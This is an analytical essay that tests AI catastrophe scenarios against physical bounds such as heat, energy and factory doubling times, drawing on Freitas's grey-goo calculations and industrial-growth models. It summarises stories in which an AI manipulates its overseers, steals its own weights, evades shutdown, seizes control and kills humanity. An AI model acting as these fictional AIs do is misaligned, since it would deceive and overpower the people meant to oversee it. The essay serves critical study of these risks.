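# Physical bottlenecks as tests of AI catastrophe scenarios

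## The catastrophe stories and how a physical estimate tests them

Writers who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often describe the danger as a story. A company builds an AI system more capable than any person, the system pursues aims that its makers did not intend, and people lose control of the world or die. These stories begin inside computers, but in most of them someone or something eventually has to build robots, generate power, make chips, or produce and deliver weapons, which all take energy, materials and time.

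Physicists, economists and engineers have published estimates of the physical resources that AI catastrophe stories would require. These estimates can help show whether the world could supply what a story requires by the date it specifies, but they cannot settle what an AI system would want or how well people would resist it. The central idea is the physical bound, a limit that energy, heat, materials or production capacity places on how fast or how far a process can go. Some bounds are hard limits, which follow from physical law and which no technology can remove, while others last only until more factories are built.

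### Four stories

The most detailed story is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, a month-by-month scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In its darker ending, an AI company automates its own research, and the resulting systems gain so much influence over the American government that December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. Large-scale building comes later, when the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI systems direct people and machines in converting existing factories to make robots. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million new robots a month. Without outside trade, the zones' economy would double in about a year, and trade shortens that time. By early 2030, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. In mid-2030, the AI kills almost everyone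 with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates more than once. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Automated coding here means that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August 2026 the group judged that real events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It also said that its forecasts assume progress is as fast as technically feasible and that no government slows it down.

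Those revised dates are for software capabilities. If the factories were delayed in the same proportion, a pace of 75 per cent would put the million robots a month in early 2030. But the two delays need not match, since a robot plant depends on machine tools and motors as well as on clever designs. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every mental task, until 2040. Even that cautious plan, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, would involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year".

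Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's story requires much less industrial capacity at the start and vastly more at the end. SuperSummary's study guide to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes Sable, an AI system whose makers test it for 16 hours on 200,000 graphics chips. Sable later steals a copy of itself, eight terabytes of data, and runs it on 2,000 chips obtained by fraud, theft or similar means. Some months later, it causes an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity within half a year. Android factories replace the dead workers.

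Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns to redesign its own mind. It then takes about a week to develop molecular machinery better than that of living cells. Its tiny factories double in number as often as once an hour, and fusion reactors multiply until the oceans boil. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this their best guess about what is physically possible, but grant that the particular technologies are speculative.

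Holden Karnofsky's version does not require superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he supposes that an AI system with roughly human abilities arrives around 2036, and he estimates how many copies of it could run. He assumes 10^30 computing operations to train the system and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The computers that trained the system could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year, a workforce equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

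In Karnofsky's scenario, copies of an AI earn money, recruit human allies and acquire a "headquarters", meaning property where they can run servers and factories, and build robots and military equipment, without anyone shutting them down. They might win by building overwhelming amounts of equipment, hacking into everyone else's, using extremely powerful weapons, or some mixture of these. Karnofsky doesn't say how many robots or weapons they would build, or when they would win.

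The fourth story, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, has a two-year deadline. An industry that doubles every year grows only fourfold in that time, so any step that needs much more than four times today's output must either rely on faster growth or do without new production.

### From a story to a number

To test a story, an analyst lists the steps it needs and finds the quantity that each one requires: so many robots, so much electricity, so many chips. Three comparisons follow. Does the quantity exceed a hard limit? Does the world already produce that much? If it does not, how fast can supply grow? For steady growth, one line of arithmetic answers the last question:

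years needed = doubling time in years × log₂ (quantity needed ÷ present supply)

The logarithm counts doublings. A thousandfold increase takes ten, because doubling ten times multiplies a quantity by 1,024. That takes ten years at one doubling a year, or five years at two. A millionfold increase takes twenty doublings, only twice as many, which is why people who are used to steady growth find these scenarios hard to judge intuitively.

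If a step in a story requires a quantity beyond a hard physical limit, that step is impossible as written, regardless of how much money or intelligence is available. For example, one kilogram of machinery that doubled every hour would outweigh the Earth after 83 hours. Growth at that rate has to stop well before then, and in the Sable story it does, because the reactors cannot shed their heat fast enough. The first day of doubling, however, would end with about 17,000 tonnes of machinery, which does not exceed any such limit.

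Far more often, the quantity a story needs is below every hard limit but above what the world now makes. If production would take longer to grow to that level than the story allows, the scenario is delayed but not refuted. For example, suppose a story needs a thousand times today's output of some machine within three years, and the industry doubles its output yearly. That growth would take about ten years, so the machines would arrive about seven years late.

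A physical estimate leaves some steps of a story unaffected, because the world already makes enough of what they need or can make enough in time. Sable's theft of 2,000 chips is one such step, since the test run in the same story used a hundred times as many. These steps can still fail for other reasons (somebody might notice the theft), but not because of a physical shortage.

The input in shortest supply, or bottleneck, limits how fast a scenario with many steps can unfold. Steps that can run in parallel take as long as the slowest one, while the times of steps that must happen in sequence add up. *AI 2027* describes a bottleneck within the computer industry. Its fictional company runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher at about fifty times human thinking speed, but progress in AI methods speeds up only about fiftyfold because the copies have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

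Many of the inputs to such tests are back-of-envelope estimates, short calculations from a few rough numbers that aim to be right within a factor of about ten. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how fast supply doubles. A tenfold error in present supply adds or removes 3.3 doublings. If supply doubles every year, the estimated date shifts by more than three years, enough to invalidate the schedule in *AI 2027*. If it doubles every three weeks, the date shifts by ten weeks, which would hardly matter. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect, because it multiplies the entire estimated wait.

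Published guesses about the doubling time vary widely. Kokotajlo and colleagues start from the present world economy, which doubles about every twenty years, and then turn to car factories, which produce about their own weight in cars in less than a year. That comparison makes doubling look too fast, because a factory copying itself would have to make presses, buildings and welding robots rather than cars, and its suppliers of steel, glass and electronics would have to double too. Kokotajlo and colleagues also mention plants and insects, which can double in weeks, and bacteria, which need only hours.

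In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo used grass and algae to set an upper bound on growth, estimating that a fully automated robot economy might in principle double every few weeks, and possibly every few hours. He expected it to start instead with a wartime-style conversion of car plants, where unskilled workers would take instructions from an AI through their phones. He thought producing enough robots would be a bigger bottleneck than teaching AI to control them.

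Thousandfold growth takes two centuries at a doubling time of twenty years, but only seven months at a doubling time of three weeks. Living things show that the faster rate is physically possible, but Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that they are poor evidence that machines will reach it. Grass assembles itself from air, water and a little soil. No robot can yet do anything similar, and each one needs motors, bearings and chips from a long chain of specialised factories.

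### Takeover and extinction

Most discussion of these stories fails to separate takeover from extinction. Takeover means that AI systems gain control that people cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies. Extinction means the death of every human being. Karnofsky's word "defeat" covers both, since he counts humanity as defeated if AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. That is reasonable for his purpose, but a physical test has to treat the two outcomes separately because they have different physical requirements.

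In *AI 2027*, people lose control a full year before the zones reach a million robots a month. The AI takes control by giving good advice, trading favours and managing its own overseers, and *AI 2027* claims that the plot would hold even if the AI had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist. Production records may show that real robot output falls far short of the scenario, which would change the date of extinction but need not change the date of takeover. Scott Alexander, a co-author, writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that computing power might limit AI progress, whereas factory build times and regulations might limit the automation of the economy. *AI 2027* rejects the first limit, arguing that smarter researchers get more out of the same computers. It therefore expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI research by AI drives rapid growth in AI ability, to run ahead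 of any industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more automated factories.

Slow robot production could give people longer to resist even a takeover that needs no robots to begin. At the end of 2027, the AI in the scenario holds off from an open coup because people could probably still shut it down. Each extra year that human crews run the power stations is another year in which they might do so. How people would use that time is a political question that can't be answered with production figures.

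Extinction scenarios depend much more heavily on industry. An AI system that killed the people who run its power stations and chip plants would soon stop running too, unless machines could take over their work. Sable acts accordingly, seeking a disease that lets it choose whom to save and keeping people working until androids can replace them. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes this dependence explicit with a scenario that needs robots but neither superintelligence nor molecular machines. People disagree about whether anyone could soon build self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that maintain and expand themselves without human labour. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* doubts that today's humanoid robots come close to human skill at handling objects.

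That argument does not cover an AI system that did not care about its own survival. Such a system would not need replacements, so a bound on self-sufficiency would not protect people from it. The remaining obstacle would be the difficulty of killing everyone, which RAND, an American research institute, has studied separately. *AI 2027* briefly mentions this difficulty in its scenario, where drones still have to find people in bunkers and sailors on submarines after the biological attack.

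### The route nobody has listed

Critics say that people who tell AI takeover stories ignore feasibility and assume scientific progress only takes more and better minds, when much of it depends on instruments, data and experiments. New weapons need precision manufacturing, particular raw materials and rounds of testing. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Recruiting large numbers of human helpers is also harder than a brief mention of blackmail and bribery suggests.

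The complaint applies strongly to Karnofsky, who carefully counts AI copies but gives almost no figures for what they build. It has less force against *AI 2027*, which gives numbers and dates. The historical examples also prove less than the critics want them to. Human organisations, working in peacetime with their own committees and budgets, took fifteen years over one aircraft, but that doesn't show that fifteen years is the minimum.

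How much a superintelligence could speed up a research project depends on how much of the project's time is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting for the physical world. If a ten-year project consisted of eight years of design and two of unavoidable testing, it would still take two years even if the design went ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some waiting would remain, but in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* they argue that physical tests would probably not hinder a superintelligence much. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues instead that knowledge of nanomachines comes only from experiments on nanomachines, so people who control the experiments could hold the technology back by years. Even this paper concludes only that the technology could be delayed. The disagreement depends on how many experiments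 a much better scientist could do without, which neither side has measured.

Defenders of the stories usually reply to such objections that a superior intelligence may find a route nobody has listed. In *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the Sable scenario "isn't a prediction". They argue that any one path becomes very unlikely once it contains enough choices, but that the outcome can be easier to predict because many paths lead to it. They compare this to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, because anyone can predict that it will win even though nobody can predict its moves.

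This reply is a fair answer to some criticism. A story can hold up without naming the exact method, and showing that Sable's barn full of robots would not work rules out only that method. But Stockfish has to follow the rules of chess, and with only a king it can never deliver checkmate, however deeply it calculates. Likewise, a method nobody has listed must still draw energy from somewhere, get rid of its heat, and use materials that exist, so the reply cannot rescue a story that breaks a hard physical limit. It also cannot defend a published date or quantity. If a story needs a million robots a month by the end of 2028, "it would find a way" does not show that they could be built in time. An author can switch to a method that needs no robots, but that is a different story with its own requirements to check.

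If the reply that intelligence would find a way is used to answer every objection, the whole claim becomes untestable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar criticism of the book, saying that it rests on vague theory and parables. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose not to rely on this reply. They write that their project would have lost much of its value if they had merely asserted that intelligence would find a way to victory.

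Epoch AI's approach is to define one technology precisely, specify the AI workers and the equipment they control, and estimate how long the work would take. The workers need not be superintelligent, which avoids the difficulty of modelling a mind nobody has encountered. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build molecular machines within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If the expert-level workers would fail, smarter ones might still succeed unless the obstacle is a hard limit. Without such a limit, the estimate only helps identify which extra ability the two sides disagree about.

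Yudkowsky and Soares rely on physical estimates themselves, so they can hardly object to the method. Their case for molecular machines starts from algae, which run on sunlight and can copy themselves in less than a day, and it borrows from a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. Allowing 100 atoms for each bit of information, Feynman calculated that all the books ever written, about 10^15 bits, would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. Living cells already stored information more densely than that in DNA, so he knew 100 atoms per bit was enough. He was right about what physics permits, but his calculation didn't estimate when anyone would build such storage. More than sixty years later, Yudkowsky and Soares report, the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card is several times wider than Feynman's cube and holds one fifty-seventh as much.

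## Physical theory: heat, energy and self-replicating machines

Of all the AI catastrophe scenarios, those with self-copying machines have the fastest growth. A microscopic machine that fed on its surroundings would need no supply chain or building site, so it would avoid most of the delays that slow a factory. But it would still need energy, and nearly all the energy it used would turn into heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. A planet covered in ordinary factories would have the same problem, and much the same calculation gives the limit in both cases.

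### Grey goo

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, warned in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that artificial "bacteria" able to eat anything might reduce all life on Earth to dust within days. This scenario, in which tiny machines turn living matter into copies of themselves, became known as "grey goo". Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, published the first systematic calculation of it in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000).

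Freitas began by ignoring heat. If every new part goes to work as soon as it exists, the total mass of machines after a time t is

M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine and τ is the time a machine takes to make its own mass. He put M₀ at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, about as much as the smallest living cells. Everything alive weighs roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, and 23 per cent of that is carbon, so carbon-based machines could reach about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms before they ran out. Getting from the first mass to the last takes 76 growth periods, each of which multiplies the total by e, or about 2.7. At 100 seconds a period, which Freitas thought a reasonable minimum, the whole process takes 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. (If a machine had to be complete before it could start copying, the population would only double in each period. It would then need 109 periods, or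 three hours.) The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes per generation, and they can digest only certain foods.

Scarce materials would slow this down, but not by much. Some designs proposed at the time needed so much sulphur that waiting for it could make each period up to 41 times longer, extending two hours to less than four days.

Heat costs far more time. Freitas took from Drexler an estimate that building a kilogram of such machinery would release about 100 megajoules (MJ). Multiplied by the mass of all living things, that comes to 5 × 10²³ joules. How fast could the Earth get rid of it? A warm body radiates power in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a warmer Earth sheds more. In Freitas's simplified model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, the Earth starts at 281 kelvin (8°C) and radiates about 343 watts from each square metre, balancing the sunlight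 it absorbs. At 285 kelvin it radiates about 362. A warming of 4°C therefore makes room for 19 extra watts per square metre, and

5 × 10²³ J ÷ (19 W/m² × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m²) ≈ 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months.

Freitas chose 4°C because he thought it was near the threshold for immediate detection by climate scientists. Machines that let the Earth warm by 19°C could finish in about seven months. In that case, heat starts to limit replication when the machines make up only 0.001% of living matter. They reach that point in less than two hours, and the last 17 doublings take the rest of the seven months.

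The radiation law in this calculation is a hard limit, but the 100 MJ per kilogram is an engineering guess. Plants and other organisms that fix carbon use about 38 MJ per kilogram, and Drexler thought 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory. At 0.1 MJ, the last doubling could take 14 hours with the same 4°C of warming, although Freitas knew of no design that came close to that efficiency. The mass is uncertain too. Freitas multiplied the 100 MJ by the mass of all living matter, but under his own carbon budget only 23 per cent of that mass can become machines. If the 100 MJ applies only to finished machines, the 20 months falls to between four and five.

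Machines that operated on bare rock would not be limited by the shortage of carbon, but they would depend on sunlight. Freitas calculated that if they captured 30 per cent of the visible light falling on all the world's land for eight hours a day, they would take about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things.

### How much warning the heat would give

Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined would be detectable early enough for a defence. He recommended constant infrared monitoring of the Earth from satellites and a moratorium on experiments with free-roaming artificial replicators.

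Hal Finney, a cryptographer, accepted most of Freitas's physics but was not reassured by it. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), posted to a mailing list that May, he pointed out that the 20 months apply only to machines that stay cool enough to avoid detection, and that hotter machines could finish sooner. He also objected to the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram, which makes the attacking machines less efficient than plants, while the defence Freitas sketched would need enough tiny robots to inspect every animal and plant cell on Earth about once a year. Finney noted that at 10 MJ per kilogram, the seven months would become three weeks.

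A day later, Finney (2000) made his most damaging point, that the machines could go from the first detectable warming to boiling the Earth's water in about ten minutes. By his figures, machines that warm the Earth to 285 kelvin release about 5 × 10¹⁵ watts, and machines that warm it to the boiling point of water release about 3.5 × 10¹⁷, or 70 times as much. That increase takes six or seven doublings at 100 seconds each. Finney rounded heavily, and putting the same temperatures through Freitas's equation gives a factor of nearly 40, or about five doublings. Converting the rest of the biosphere would still take about three weeks, but Finney remarked that the heat would have killed everything by then.

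This timing needs correcting because temperature lags behind heat output. Freitas gave the heat capacity of the atmosphere as 5 × 10²¹ joules per degree. At the output that would eventually heat the Earth to boiling point, the atmosphere would take about two weeks to reach that temperature. Living matter in contact with the machines would cook much sooner. But the lag would also delay detection by defenders, since a global thermometer would be slow to register the first 4°C of warming. Robert Bradbury, who had prepared the online edition of Freitas's paper, trusted infrared sensors to pick out small hot spots. Finney doubted that growth spread thinly over the whole planet would produce any.

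Peter McCluskey (2000), replying on another mailing list, questioned whether the heat limit shows how fast machines could destroy the biosphere. Freitas had calculated a minimum time for converting the biosphere into machines, and killing something takes much less energy than converting it. McCluskey suggested that if machines converted only a tenth of what they destroyed, destruction could spread ten times faster than the heat calculation implies. He also doubted that detection was the main difficulty, since people have spotted epidemics, wildfires and invasions early and still failed to stop them.

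These objections do not refute the physics, but they change what conclusions it can support. The heat limit shows that nobody could turn the biosphere into machines in an afternoon, at least with efficiencies close to those Freitas considered plausible. It does not show that people would survive the attempt. It sets a minimum length for the warning, which would help only defenders who already had a way to use the time.

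### Could anyone build such machines?

Drexler himself gave up the idea that self-replicating machines would run out of control by accident. In June 2004, as University of Toronto Magazine reported, he and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that runaway replication faced too many barriers. The chemicals in nature are too varied for one machine to use them all, and manufacturers can build useful devices that cannot move about, run on natural resources or mutate. Freitas had already judged an accident very unlikely. In the AI scenarios, however, something builds the machines on purpose, so those scenarios depend on whether anyone can build them at all.

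Drexler argues from an analogy with factories and, like Yudkowsky and Soares, from the example of living cells. In ordinary chemistry, reactive molecules mix and collide at random. Drexler proposed holding them in place mechanically, so that machinery could build strong, diamond-like structures a few atoms at a time. He added calculations of speed, error rates and heat in his 1991 doctoral thesis and his book *Nanosystems* (1992).

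Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought the proposal rested on a misunderstanding of chemistry. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a reaction involves many neighbouring atoms at once, so a machine that controlled them all would need more "fingers" than could fit into the space. The atoms would also stick to the fingers instead of going where they were wanted. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes position molecules without any. Smalley then asked how anything like an enzyme could work without water, and how anything that worked in water could build materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Neither man persuaded the other. *grey goo is unlikely*, a later sceptical essay, mentions the complaint that Smalley had refuted an unworkable scheme of his own invention. It then makes narrower objections to machines that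 are supposed to outdo living cells. It argues that very small objects cannot keep one part hot and another cool, which rules out copying the way most 3D printers work. It also argues that a machine made largely of rare elements would run short of them outside a controlled environment, just as algae and bacteria often run short of iron.

There is little laboratory evidence. In the early 2000s Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed to build a factory, possibly small enough for a desktop, that would make diamond-like products from simple inputs such as natural gas. The planned factory was far from grey goo, since it needed purified feedstock, mains electricity and a cooling system. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal reviewed the project in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). The project's timetable had called for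 basic demonstrations, programmable assembly and mass parallel assembly by 2023, with commercial factories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the project's list was theoretical or computational, including about a dozen peer-reviewed articles. The project also had much less money than its founders wanted, so its failure is only weak evidence that such a factory is impossible, though it is better evidence that human researchers in 2023 were nowhere near building one.

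The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" in titotal's title comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and titotal traced his use of it back to a tweet from September 2021. The phrase does not appear in the scientific literature. Yudkowsky offers diamondoid bacteria as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, with better options probably available. He argues that flesh is weak because comparatively feeble forces hold much of it together, whereas strong chemical bonds run all the way through diamond. He also argues that evolution could never have found such designs because it works by small changes. titotal objected that the chain of a protein has strong bonds too, and that weaker forces mainly hold its folds in place. Stiffness can also be a drawback, because enzymes can depend partly on flexibility to work.

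Several readers objected that the review assessed what human laboratories might soon achieve, when the worry concerns an AI far more capable than human scientists. They said that an AI that needed weeks to run one simulation might wait. Others said that diamond was not essential, since heavily engineered microbes might serve the same purpose. titotal answered that the review examined one proposed method and had never claimed to refute AI risk in general, and asked what could count as evidence against a method if not the physical difficulty of carrying it out.

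titotal has the better of that last exchange. If the leading example turns out to be much harder than advertised, confidence in the wider claim should fall at least a little, even when other examples remain. Moving from diamond to engineered microbes also changes which evidence applies. Microbes certainly exist and copy themselves, but then the relevant record is that of biology, with its slower growth, its limited diets and its hosts with immune systems.

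### Waste heat from a growing industry

The same radiation law would also constrain ordinary industry, but later. People worldwide use about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts, and practically all of it ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, that is 0.04 watts per square metre. After six doublings, energy use would reach 1,280 TW, or 2.5 watts per square metre. That is nearly as much as the 2.7 watts per square metre that human greenhouse gases now add, the figure used in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024).

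Balbi and Lingam convert added heat into warming with a formula that follows from the radiation law:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^¼ − 1]

Here Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the sunlight arriving above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), A is the share of it that the Earth reflects (about 0.3), and T₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin. The formula gives these results:

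| Doublings of world energy use | Energy use | Heat per square metre | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.04 W | 0.01°C |
| 3 | 160 TW | 0.3 W | 0.1°C |
| 6 | 1,280 TW | 2.5 W | 0.8°C |
| 9 | 10,240 TW | 20 W | 6°C |
| 12 | 81,920 TW | 160 W | 40°C |

The true warming would probably be greater, because the formula leaves out knock-on effects, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam suggest that a rapid rise of 6°C could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At about 42°C the planet would start to lose its surface water. Nine doublings would therefore be catastrophic for most living things, and twelve would bring the planet close to losing its oceans.

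How soon that happens depends almost entirely on the growth rate. Nine doublings take more than 300 years at 2 per cent a year, roughly the average of the industrial era, but only nine years at one doubling a year, the pace *AI 2027* describes for its robot zones. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated in 1969 that, at the growth rate of the time, heat from human energy use would rival the heat Earth receives from the Sun within two centuries.

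Ground-based solar power delays the heating problem because most of the sunlight that falls on a panel would have warmed the ground anyway. The panel converts some of that energy into electricity, which becomes heat where it is used. The only added heat comes from light that the ground would have reflected into space. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels instead release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. In Balbi and Lingam's formula, a perfectly black and perfectly efficient panel replacing a surface that reflects 30 per cent of the light adds only 0.3 joules of heat for each joule it delivers.

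Real panels do worse. One that turned 20 per cent of the light into electricity would add about 1.5 joules of heat for each joule of electricity if it replaced the same surface, and almost none if it replaced ground as dark as itself. A fusion or coal plant that turned 40 per cent of its heat into electricity would release 2.5. Solar power is therefore better but not free, and it has a ceiling. All the sunlight that reaches the Earth amounts to about 13 doublings of present energy use. (How quickly solar panels repay the energy that went into making them is a separate matter, which affects the growth rate itself.)

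Several papers from 2026 claim that computing will bring us close to this limit. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, predict that heat will be the main bottleneck on AI in the coming decades, ahead of data and money, but they do not estimate how much heat the Earth can tolerate. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) also identifies a "thermal barrier" as the likely first constraint.

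Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that if energy use grows by 15 per cent a year, waste heat will bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) calls this an upper bound, since people would die long before the water boiled. At the same growth rate, Balbi and Lingam's 6°C of warming would arrive after about 42 years.

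The main weakness in Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation is that it applies the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity demand, 15 per cent, to all the energy the world uses. They report that AI used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy use. Starting the 15 per cent growth from AI's actual share delays the boiling date by at least 28 years. A smaller error is that their result implies a starting temperature of about 255 kelvin, which is what the Earth would have without greenhouse gases. Using the actual 288 kelvin brings the date forward by five years. The date also depends on the assumption that the growth will continue for decades, through 14 doublings.

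*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), a second paper by the same pair, gives a "6.5-year countdown" to warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. It estimates that the oceans' upper layer and the rest of the climate system can absorb about 1.42 × 10²³ joules before the world warms by the remaining 0.3°C. The Earth is gaining 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, so this would take 6.5 years. Greenhouse gases cause nearly all of that gain, so the countdown is essentially a forecast of greenhouse warming, and Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that AI's heat is a minor factor for now. All the energy that people use in a year, 633 × 10¹⁸ joules, equals less than 3 per cent of the gain, and AI's share equals less than 0.05 per cent. Zhu and Zhu also suggest that unrestrained AI growth could cut the countdown to four or five years. For waste heat to do that, AI would have to use, on average from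 now on, between 10 and 21 times as much energy as all of humanity uses today.

A claim about local heat fails for a similar reason. Fortune (2026) reported a study, led from the University of Cambridge, which found that land surfaces around more than 6,000 data centres had warmed by about 2°C on average. The blogger Andy Masley checked whether the machines' heat could cause this. A large data centre draws 100 megawatts, which is 12.5 watts per square metre when spread over a circle 1.6 kilometres in radius. The study reports 1.5°C of warming at that distance, which would take at least 15 watts per square metre to sustain, so the heat would be insufficient even if all of it went into the ground. In practice most of it rises and blows away, and Masley estimates that it explains 1 to 3 per cent of the measured warming. He attributes the rest to roofs and car parks, which are hotter than the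 grass they replaced, though he admits that he cannot explain why the readings jump when a centre opens. Data centres can still warm the air close to them. According to DW, researchers in Phoenix, Arizona, found air up to 2°C warmer near a large data centre, with effects reaching half a kilometre.

Waste heat sets a hard limit only on industry at the Earth's surface. If that limit ever became the bottleneck, industry could move to space. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, expect computing to go into orbit, and *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests the same move. In their first paper, Zhu and Zhu treat orbit as a useful place to isolate heat, but in their second they say that poor cooling and costly launches rule it out at any meaningful scale. Cooling in a vacuum is hard but possible. At room temperature,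 a flat radiator facing empty space on both sides needs about one square kilometre to shed a gigawatt.

None of this interferes with the schedule in *AI 2027*. If all the world's energy use, not just that of the robot zones, doubled three times by 2030, the waste heat would warm the Earth by about a tenth of a degree. If the doubling continued, heat would begin to threaten people some years later. This would happen before heat impaired the machines, many of which can work at temperatures that kill people, so an AI system that did not care about living things would have no reason to stop increasing energy use at 6°C of warming.

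Boiling the oceans, as happens in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, would take far more energy. By Freitas's figures, warming all the seawater on Earth by one degree takes 6 × 10²⁴ joules. Heating it to boiling within a year would take nearly a million times the power people use today, or about twenty doublings.

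## Models from industrial accounts: how fast an automated economy could grow

Energy use would have to double about twenty times from today's level to boil the oceans. That would take four centuries at the world economy's present pace, or twenty years at one doubling a year. At present the supply of workers limits how fast factories can expand, because a firm that doubles its plant also has to find people to run it. If robots and AI systems could do every job, factories could make their own workers. Which pace is closer to the truth would then depend on how quickly the whole set of mines, mills, power stations and machine shops could build a second set.

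### Two rough estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a research note they describe as rough, divides an industrial explosion into three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, for instance by watching through a phone's camera and giving each person advice. Robots then take over the physical work and begin to build more robot factories. Finally, atomic-scale machines replace ordinary robots, because small things take less time to build than large ones.

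They estimate that AI direction would increase output about tenfold by doubling what each worker produces, tripling firms' output through better organisation, and doubling the number of people in manual jobs. Multiplying these gains assumes that labour is the only limit on output. To produce ten times as much steel, the industry would also need ten times as much ore and power, and probably far more furnaces, so the gain would be smaller until someone supplied those too.

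Davidson and Hadshar made two estimates of the initial doubling time for the robot stage. One compares what factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. According to the note, American manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures must be in trillions, because all private productive capital in the United States comes to about $27 trillion, and manufacturing can hardly own only a five-thousandth of it. The error doesn't affect the estimate, which depends only on the ratio between the two figures. That ratio suggests that factories need about two years to produce their own value. Compounding would shorten the doubling time to about 17 months, since new equipment starts producing before the two years are up, although wear would lengthen it again. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that AI management would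 speed up this process by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to a year or less.

The other estimate starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, because the factory's owner can recover that cost over about ten years. If the robot population doubled every year, the owner would have to recover it in one. Allowing for this and for the expense of building factories quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI thinking might then halve it. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight. Their confidence in the final figure is also limited, since they settle on "a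 few years" in one passage of the appendix.

They expect growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper. From price records in other industries, they guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. They take days or weeks as the eventual limit on doubling time, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. To check that robots could get cheap enough before the Earth filled up, they extend the price trends from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion. No price record covers a billionfold increase, and that many robots would use some 10,000 terawatts, enough for waste heat to become a planetary problem.

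### The Von Neumann growth rate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving who has a physics doctorate, replaced these ratios with a model of the whole economy. Binder's essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) draws on input-output tables, the official statistics on what each industry buys from every other. For aluminium smelting, for example, the tables list the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables cover the machines and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out.

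The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then adopted the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for war.

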